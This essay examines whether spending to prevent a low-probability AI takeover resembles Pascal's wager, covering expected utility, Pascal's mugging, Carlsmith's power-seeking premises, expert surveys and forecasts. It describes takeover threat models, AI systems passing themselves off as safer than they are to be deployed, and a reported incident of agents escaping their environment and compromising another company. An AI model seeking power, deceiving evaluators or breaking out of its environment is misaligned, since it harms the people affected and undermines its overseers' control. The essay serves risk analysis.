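# Low-probability AI takeover in expected-utility reasoning, and the comparison with Pascal's wager

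## Expected utility, Pascal's wager and the takeover question

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Some people who think a takeover is unlikely still want to spend heavily on preventing it, because a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can exceed a certain benefit of ordinary size. Critics reply that this argument repeats Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for religious belief in which any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite cost. An argument that works however small the probability is would work for any disaster a person can describe, which suggests that it is flawed.

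Whether the comparison with Pascal's wager is fair depends partly on the probabilities and stakes, and partly on the rule used to turn them into a decision. The standard rule has two versions, and the difference between them matters more as the stakes grow.

### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. A lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli thought that a very poor man who held this ticket would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, but that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price.

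Both can be right because a thousand ducats do more for a pauper than for a rich man. Bernoulli therefore replaced money with utility, a measure of how much good the money does its owner. He supposed that each small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Expected utility is calculated in the same way as expected value, but with utility in place of money. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats for any owner. A beggar whose earning power is worth 100 ducats would end up with either 100 or 20,100, and on Bernoulli's scale that gamble is as good as having about 1,418 for sure. The ticket is therefore worth roughly 1,300 ducats to him, and he would gain a lot by selling it for 9,000. To a man who already owns 100,000 ducats, the same ticket is worth about 9,500.

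The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over every outcome o, of P(o) × U(o), where P(o) is the probability of o if one does A and U(o) is the utility of o. Under expected utility theory, people should choose the act with the highest expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, theorists often interpret the probabilities as degrees of belief. A calculation about AI takeover has to use this interpretation because there are no past takeovers to count. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of what a person prefers, while the philosopher John Broome treats it as a measure of how good an outcome is. Broome's reading suits a charity or a government choosing on behalf of other people.

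The size of the gaps between utilities matters as well as their order. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. An expected-utility calculation therefore requires an estimate of how much worse human extinction would be than a thousand deaths.

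A companion entry on rivals to expected utility theory, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes the theory as still the prevailing account of rational choice. It counts infinite or unbounded value, a problem as old as the theory, among four major challenges to it.

### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal made his argument in the *Pensées*, a collection of notes published after his death. He argued that a person who cannot know whether God exists does better to bet that God does, by taking up a religious life and letting belief follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Pascal's Wager* sets the argument out as a table of two acts and two states of the world. In the table, a, b and c stand for any finite numbers, and p is the probability that God exists.

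| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

Wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a, which is infinite whenever p is above zero. Wagering against God has an expected utility of p × b + (1 − p) × c, which is finite. Anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability and maximises expected utility must therefore wager for God. Critics have attacked nearly every entry in the table. Diderot, for instance, remarked that an imam could reason the same way. The infinite utility is the entry relevant to catastrophes.

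With a finite prize, probability and size trade off against each other, so halving the chance of winning halves the value of the gamble. This trade-off disappears when the prize is infinite, because a chance of one in ten and a chance of one in a trillion both give an infinite expected utility. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, shows how this conflicts with an assumption of standard decision theory called continuity. Suppose someone prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between salvation and nothing that the person finds exactly as good as the dollar. But if salvation has infinite utility, no such gamble exists, because the person prefers any chance of salvation above zero to the dollar, and prefers the dollar when the chance is zero. The classic formulations of the theory therefore exclude infinite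 utilities.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed an objection that grants all of Pascal's premises. Someone could adopt a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice to chance, by tossing a fair coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite. Wagering for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins, also has infinite expected utility. Even a person who ignores the question and has a beer has some chance of ending up a believer, and so does a practising devil worshipper. Every act therefore has infinite expected utility, so the rule that lets Pascal's argument work for any positive probability, however small, gives no reason to prefer one act to another.

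Defenders have tried to break the tie. George Schlesinger proposed that, among acts with infinite expectation, one should choose the act most likely to win the prize. This is sensible advice, but Hájek points out that it adds a new premise to Pascal's argument. Bradley Monton, in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011), argued that a person whose die comes up wrong is back where they started, with the same reason to roll again. He concluded that someone who keeps rolling will wager for God sooner or later, and might as well do so at once. Robertson replied that this fails if the odds worsen quickly enough. With a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one and so on, the chance of ever wagering for God is only one half.

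A 90 percent chance of heaven is better than a 10 percent chance, but ordinary arithmetic with infinity gives both the same infinite expected value. Hájek and Jackson describe a simpler repair, which is to replace the infinite reward with a finite one. Pascal was writing for a finite number of readers, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them assigns to God's existence. Some very large finite reward would persuade even the reader who assigns that probability, and the argument would work without the problems above.

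Pascal's original mistake also appears in arguments about catastrophes. The encyclopedia's entry mentions a 1970s argument, criticised by the philosopher Stephen Stich, for banning all research on recombinant DNA if there was even the smallest possibility of creating an unstoppable germ. The most natural reading is that the argument gives the germ an infinitely negative utility. Hájek's objection then applies with the sign reversed. Even under a ban, there is some chance that somebody will make the germ in secret or by accident, so banning the research and allowing it both have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the calculation cannot recommend the ban. An expected-utility argument for preventing a catastrophe therefore has to assign the loss a finite value.

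### Muggings with finite payoffs

Finite numbers raise a different problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, named Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, in which 3↑↑3 is already about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

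Yudkowsky argues that even the tiny probability we would naturally give such an absurd threat may not be small enough. He uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, in which the probability of a hypothesis halves with each binary digit added to the shortest computer program that describes it. But a huge number of victims takes only a few symbols to write down. When the stranger adds one more arrow, the threat becomes slightly more complicated and so somewhat less probable, while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger factor. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the number of victims, therefore rises without limit as arrows are added.

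The chance that paying would cause the killings offsets the chance that it would prevent them only if the two cancel exactly. Any difference, however minute, would still outweigh everything else once multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he could not state the rule that justified refusing, and he left the problem open. He worried about an AI built to follow the calculation to the letter, since it would have no instinct to dismiss the stranger.

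The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), retold the story as a dialogue in which the victim is Pascal himself and the mugger has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to bring back ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet the next day. Pascal puts the odds of that at perhaps one in a thousand and declines. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers the odds, because he doubts that the man has so much money, and declines again. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. He values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet, because his expected gain is 100 happy days, minus the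 one he gives up.

If Pascal makes a mistake, it is naming a probability before he hears the size of the promise. When the mugger was offering money, Pascal's doubts grew with the offer and protected him. Neither mugger can exploit a victim whose probabilities always fall at least as fast as the promises rise. Yudkowsky's version is a reason to think that a reasonable person's probabilities might not fall that fast.

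Hájek's objection does not help Pascal against the mugger. If Pascal tossed a coin and handed over his wallet only on heads, his expected gain would be about 50 days instead of 99, so this mixed strategy no longer ties with handing it over outright. The bet also satisfies continuity. Pascal should refuse if the probability of receiving the promised days is below one in 1,000 quadrillion, because they are then no longer worth the wallet. The original wager has no such threshold, but a bet with any fixed finite payoff does, and a person can ask whether the evidence puts the probability above or below it.

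A single finite payoff always has a finite expected value, but an endless list of them may not. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one dollar to the expected value (a half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected value is infinite, although the player has a three in four chance of winning no more than $4. Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus posed an early version of the puzzle in 1713, and Bernoulli proposed the logarithmic scale as an answer to it. In Bernoulli's version, where the prizes are half as large, the game is worth about six ducats to a man who owns a thousand.

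That settles the matter for money, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the puzzle returns if the prizes are amounts of utility that double in the same way. Anyone who gives even the slightest credence to an offer of such a game must also assign that offer infinite value. Even when every outcome has finite utility, the expected utility stays finite only if the outcomes have an upper limit or their probabilities shrink fast enough to offset their growth.

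### Takeover, extinction and a worked example

A takeover need not kill everyone. People might live on, well or badly, under AI systems that permanently control humanity's future. Such a takeover could still be an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests that a takeover by AIs with aims opposed to ours would probably kill a large share of people but is unlikely to cause extinction, though it describes this reasoning as very speculative.

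The simplest case to calculate is a takeover that kills everyone. Suppose a fund can spend $1 billion in one of two ways. Option A saves 250,000 lives for certain, at about $4,000 a life. Option B lowers the probability of a takeover that kills all 8.2 billion people by 1 in 100,000. Hájek and Jackson discuss a choice with the same structure, between saving 1,000 people from malaria for certain and a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion. They use it to introduce fanaticism, the thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh a certain good if the possible gain is large enough.

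| | Probability of making a difference | Lives saved if it does | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Certain | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Option B | 1 in 100,000 | 8.2 billion | 82,000 |

If only living people count, Option A saves about three times as many lives in expectation as Option B, which costs roughly $12,200 per expected life saved. The two options would be equal if the money spent on Option B lowered the probability of a takeover by about 3 in 100,000, since 250,000 divided by 8.2 billion is about 0.00003. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much $1 billion would change that probability, and $4,000 is a round figure for the cost of saving a life.

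The 1 in 100,000 is the probability that the money makes a difference, not the probability of a takeover. Option B has the same expected effect whether it lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9.999 percent or from 0.01 percent to 0.009 percent. The table does not yet distinguish expected value from expected utility. If the fund gives every life the same weight however many it saves, the two rank the options the same way. A fund that gave less weight to the billionth life than to the first would value Option B below its expected value, much as Bernoulli's pauper does with the lottery ticket.

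Option B has the high stakes of a Pascal's mugging but differs from one in other ways. The entry on *Pascal's mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing as much good as possible with one's money and career, reserves the term for cases with both very high stakes and very small probabilities, and criticizes applying it to high stakes alone. Option B's probability is a hundred billion times larger than the one Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the same site, observes that people routinely insure or guard against dangers with a probability of one in a million, and Option B's 1 in 100,000 is ten times that. The 8.2 billion also comes from a count of living people, whereas the mugger can promise any number he likes. With these inputs, the fund would reject Option B on plain expected value, while an argument that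 wins at any odds would favor it.

If the loss from a takeover were infinite, Option B would win with any reduction in the probability above zero, whether 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. But tossing a coin between the two options would do equally well, and so would Option A if there were some chance that one of the 250,000 people it saved would later help to prevent a takeover.

If a takeover would kill only some people, the calculation stays the same but the numbers change. Redwood Research suggests that, on typical views, it should make little practical difference whether one expects 25 percent of people to die in a takeover or 90 percent, but the difference matters a good deal to a fund that counts lives. At 25 percent, Option B saves 20,500 people in expectation, and it would have to lower the probability of takeover by about 12 in 100,000 to match Option A. Preventing a takeover that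 killed no one would add nothing to Option B's total, whatever else people would have lost, because the table counts only deaths.

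## Estimating the probability of an AI takeover

To estimate how much its $1 billion would change the probability of a takeover, the fund in the example first needs the baseline risk, which is the probability of a takeover if the fund does nothing. Because there are no past takeovers to count, researchers either break a takeover into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask experts for a single number. The estimates range from less than 0.01 percent to more than 99 percent, partly because they cover different events and different periods.

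### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, made a detailed early attempt at the step-by-step method. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would allow them to do. They are labelled "strategic AI" in the table. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

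| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build strategic AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Strategic AI that does not seek power against people's wishes is much harder to build than strategic AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
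| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65 percent for building strategic AI on his own forecast of AI progress. He then gave an 80 percent probability to there being strong incentives to build it, because planning and an understanding of power would help with many tasks that people want done. The other 20 percent covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do these tasks and none of them plans strategically.

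He found the next premise, which concerns alignment (building systems whose aims match what people intend), much harder to think about. He expected a fully safe system to be very difficult to build, because developers select for good performance on some measure of behaviour without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve that. He also expected testing, regulation and the threat of liability to discourage companies from deploying systems of doubtful safety. A system could pass itself off as safer than it is, but only if it had something to gain from deployment and nobody caught it.

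If unsafe systems are much easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive, somebody will probably deploy one. Carlsmith estimated a 65 percent chance that the resulting damage would exceed $1 trillion, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He did not go higher because he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. The loss of all human control is a much larger step, and he estimated a 40 percent chance that damage on that scale would lead to it. The world would be in serious trouble by then, but it might still bring the systems under control.

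Permanent disempowerment by AI systems is an AI takeover, so these numbers imply a 5.4 percent probability of a takeover by 2070. The last premise lowers the total slightly to allow for the chance that the future would be good anyway. When Carlsmith put low and high values into the premises, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10 percent.

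### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

Recent evidence is most relevant to whether people will be able to build strategic AI. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 edition. People inside the companies now expect large changes sooner. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A comment published alongside it reports that AI agents can already find and exploit weaknesses in real software, and hacking is one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. A 65 percent probability that people will be able to build strategic AI by 2070 now looks too low.

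The incentives are also easier to see than they were in 2021. The employees describe intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and companies already sell agents that plan and act for their users.

Even so, making both premises certain would only about double Carlsmith's estimate. If his other numbers stayed the same, the probability of a takeover would be 40 percent of 65 percent of 40 percent, or 10.4 percent. Anyone whose estimate is much higher must also be more pessimistic about alignment, or about how people would respond when systems misbehave. The arrival date may also affect those other premises, since faster progress leaves less time to learn from failures.

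Evidence about misbehaviour is harder to interpret. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment earlier that year and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This weakens the argument that developers will keep control of their agents by default. But an agent can break into another company's computers in the course of a task without trying to gain lasting power, and the damage was far below $1 trillion.

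OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the incident. Carlsmith expected accidents of this kind to prompt corrections, and this was one reason he doubted the last steps to disempowerment. The incident can therefore raise the probability that AI systems seek power while lowering the probability that they keep it, by an amount that depends on whether the response lasts.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios described it in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down. This finding is more reassuring about the risk over the next few months than about the risk by 2070.

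### Errors in each direction

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose that alignment has a 50 percent chance of proving hard, and that a trillion-dollar accident happens if and only if it is hard. Each event has a probability of 50 percent, and so does the combination, but multiplying the two figures gives 25 percent. Carlsmith warned that people find it difficult to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are.

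Merely adding premises can also lower the total probability, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Six premises at 90 percent each give a total of 53 percent, and ten give 35 percent. To check for this effect, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. He gave this check little weight because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

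The list omits some routes to disaster. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore called his figure a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two to cover such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, but those are not AI takeovers.

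A vivid scenario causes the opposite error. Details make a story easier to imagine, and so more convincing, although every added detail makes it less probable. Carlsmith worried about this in his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody considered when discussing them. He also noted that the friends and colleagues he discussed the subject with were mostly people who already worried about it.

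The two errors do not predictably cancel out. Splitting an argument into steps at least lets people see where they disagree, whereas a single overall guess can rest on just as many unstated assumptions.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is the usual source for AI researchers' views. Of its 2,778 respondents, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

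This outcome includes both extinction and a takeover that people survive, and the question had no time limit. When Grace and colleagues instead asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome, the median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question. These figures cannot both be right, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome look more likely, much as a vivid scenario does.

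The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people already worried about extinction. If others declined for the same reason, the respondents are more worried than the field as a whole. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, so the effect could be large.

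*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that did not include a question about extinction. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent said that AI has more benefits than risks and 9 percent said the reverse. The survey also included the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and the answers did not centre on existential threats, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5 percent, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before the advances of the following two years.

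Survey estimates depend partly on who responds. Before a Harvard event on AI existential risk, audience members answered a question adapted from the one by Grace and colleagues, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from Grace and colleagues' result partly to who chose to attend, and also to small changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

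Forecasting tournaments try to produce better estimates by recruiting people with a record of accuracy and having them argue with experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one from June to October 2022, with 169 participants, according to a summary the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. Some were experts on existential risks and others were superforecasters, people who had predicted events accurately over short periods, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups' estimates of the risk from AI differed by roughly a factor of ten.

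The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and had them work through their differences. It reports that the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Careful people answering the same question can therefore still disagree after discussing it, though the figures are little evidence of how common each view is, since the organisers chose people for their disagreement. The superforecasters' record of success over a year or two is some reason to trust them, but nobody has a record of forecasting events like this one.

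The institute's newest figures come from a panel that it surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The question concerned a catastrophe caused directly by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's answer depends heavily on how far AI has progressed by 2030:

| State of AI in 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
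|---|---|---|---|
| A capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Much of the uncertainty in Carlsmith's argument is about the same question. The panel's forecasts were for a catastrophe on that scale rather than for a takeover, so they exclude a takeover that killed few people and might include a catastrophe in which AI systems never gained control.

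Estimates rise quickly with a looser definition of catastrophe. In a study by MIT researchers published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the threshold for a catastrophe was $100 billion in losses, which is less than the roughly $160 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost.

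Kauk asked 241 language models the question used by Grace and colleagues and got a median answer of 10 percent, with most answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. These answers are not independent evidence, because the models were probably trained on published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Individual estimates in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether alignment methods hold up, supported Coxon's warning but stayed at the company. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Hubinger put the probability of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic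 still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the probability of extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, and expected the actions of the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. The figure reflects his belief that several basic questions about AI will stay open until it is too late to change course, and he did not claim it was precise.

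Older estimates are still cited too. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 percent, though he calls such numbers gut feelings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). News reports often list his figure among estimates of extinction, but a disaster could fit that description without killing everyone or putting AI systems in control.

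The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field and the founder of AMI Labs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01 percent, and Axios quotes him as calling the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is at the other end of both lists, at 99.9 percent or more. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

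When several people each put the probability at 10 percent, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Many of them have read the same arguments and work together, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose careers in AI safety. Warnings from people inside the companies are still some evidence, because these people know the systems well and have financial reasons to say the opposite. Some critics saw Hubinger's post as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, but Hubinger's position resembles what others in the field have said for years.

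### A range for the baseline risk

The main estimates are easier to compare when the outcome and the period stand beside each number.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 2021 premises | AI takeover | By 2070 | 5.4% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% or 10%, by wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 22 participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (concerned) |
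| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% or 10%, by pace of progress |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of AI | No end date | About 50% |

Hubinger's figure is far more pessimistic than the others, despite being numerically close to them, because it covers only a decade. A 10 percent risk in every decade would compound to about 54 percent by 2100, although the danger might well pass or peak earlier. Carlsmith's original total is equivalent to about 1 percent a decade. Whether an estimate is for takeover or extinction matters as much as the period it covers. If only a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, a 10 percent chance of extinction by takeover would mean a 40 percent chance of takeover.

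An estimate of roughly 1 to 50 percent for the probability of an AI takeover by 2100 is defensible. Given recent progress, it is reasonable to treat the arrival of strategic AI, and the incentives to build it, as close to certain over that period. The estimate then depends on three premises: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, unsafe systems do enormous damage, and people fail to regain control. Giving each premise a 20 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, results in a 0.8 percent chance of takeover, while giving each 80 percent results in 51 percent. The evidence so far does not justify estimates much below or above this range.

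By the same arithmetic, the sceptics' 0.12 percent requires a probability of about 11 percent for each of the three premises, and LeCun's figure requires less than 5 percent for each. A person could instead reach estimates this low by doubting that strategic AI will arrive this century, though that was easier to doubt in 2022 than it is now. Much of the remaining disagreement is about human behaviour. People who expect the first serious accidents to produce lasting controls give much lower estimates than people who expect competition to continue regardless.

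Even 0.12 percent is about 1 in 830, while the Pascal in Bostrom's thought experiment put the mugger's chance of delivering at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The baseline risk limits what Option B can plausibly achieve, although it does not determine how much $1 billion would reduce the risk. Lowering the probability of a deadly takeover by 1 in 100,000 means removing 1/1,000 of the risk if the baseline is 1 percent, and 1/50,000 if it is 50 percent. If LeCun is right, the fund would have to remove more than a tenth of the risk.

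## Estimating how much an action changes the risk

The fund's $1 billion buys only a change in the risk of a catastrophe, and that change could be tiny even if the risk is large. People who worry about AI often answer the comparison with Pascal's wager by saying that someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent is not relying on a one-in-a-quadrillion possibility. But the 10 percent is the baseline risk, not the amount by which the money would change it.

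### Large risks and small differences

The blogger Ozy Brennan defends the reply in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave numbers like 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but the future was big enough to make up for it. People reason about 10 percent chances all the time. For example, someone who knows that the library gives out free ice cream one day a week, but has forgotten which day, might sensibly drop in to check. Brennan's own guess is about 1 percent, which is also an ordinary number, roughly the share of people who have red hair.

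Brennan agrees that reasoning about one-in-a-sextillion chances goes wrong, because at that scale a person has to consider every other equally remote possibility. Delaying a stranger on his way home might lead him and his wife to conceive a different child, who grows up to be the wisest person in history. Human extinction might clear the way for a species of blissfully happy crabs. Nobody knows whether these outcomes are more or less likely than one in a sextillion, or can tell which way the calculation comes out as a result.

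The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) took a similar position in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He was wary of calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero", because the word suggests "very small". He denied making an argument like Pascal's and put the probability over the next 100 years at around 10 percent.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks that this reply uses the wrong number. ("P(doom)" is slang for the baseline risk.) In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is a one in a bajillion chance that the stranger can do this, but the stranger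 replies that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When the passer-by objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger answers that it cannot be one, because the probability of hell is 50 percent.

This answer doesn't give the passer-by a reason to hand over the wallet. The 50 percent is the probability of hell if the passer-by does nothing. The value of the offer depends on the probability that paying would turn tails into heads, which is still one in a bajillion. Similarly, we can't infer much from a 10 percent risk of takeover about whether a particular donation, career or law would prevent one. A reader who works in AI safety commented on Brennan's post that the risk may be substantial while a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

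Thornley nevertheless concludes that AI safety is not a Pascal's mugging. He thinks the outcome is still open, and that his readers are at most about four personal connections away from the presidents and chief executives who will shape it. This is a weak basis for any particular probability, because many people are about that close to a president and few of them ever change a president's decisions. Still, influence through acquaintances is a familiar kind of influence, unlike power over God's coin.

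The example also leaves out the possibility of doing harm. The stranger can only help or do nothing, but work intended to make AI safer can make it more dangerous. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who discussed, without endorsing it, the idea that publicity about the danger helped to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI progress. The probability of making a difference is therefore the chance that an action prevents a takeover minus the chance that it causes one. If spending $1 billion had a 3 in 100,000 chance of preventing a takeover and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing one, the net change would be Option B's 1 in 100,000. If the two chances were reversed, the fund's spending would increase the risk of a takeover by 1 in 100,000.

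### What $10,000 or $1 billion might achieve

Option B's 1 in 100,000 matches an estimate in Petra Kosonen's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). Kosonen imagines a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000. Malaria nets save a life for a little over $4,000, so spending the money on them would save about 2.5 lives. To estimate how much the same money could reduce the risk of extinction, Kosonen starts with a much larger programme and assumes that a donor who pays a given share of its cost produces the same share of its effect.

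| Use of the $10,000 | Assumed risk over 100 years | Assumed effect of the full programme | Change in the risk from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 15 billion | $1.2 billion removes 5% of the risk | 1 in 33,000 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 22,000 | $250 billion removes 1% | 1 in 50 trillion |
| AI safety | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion removes 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

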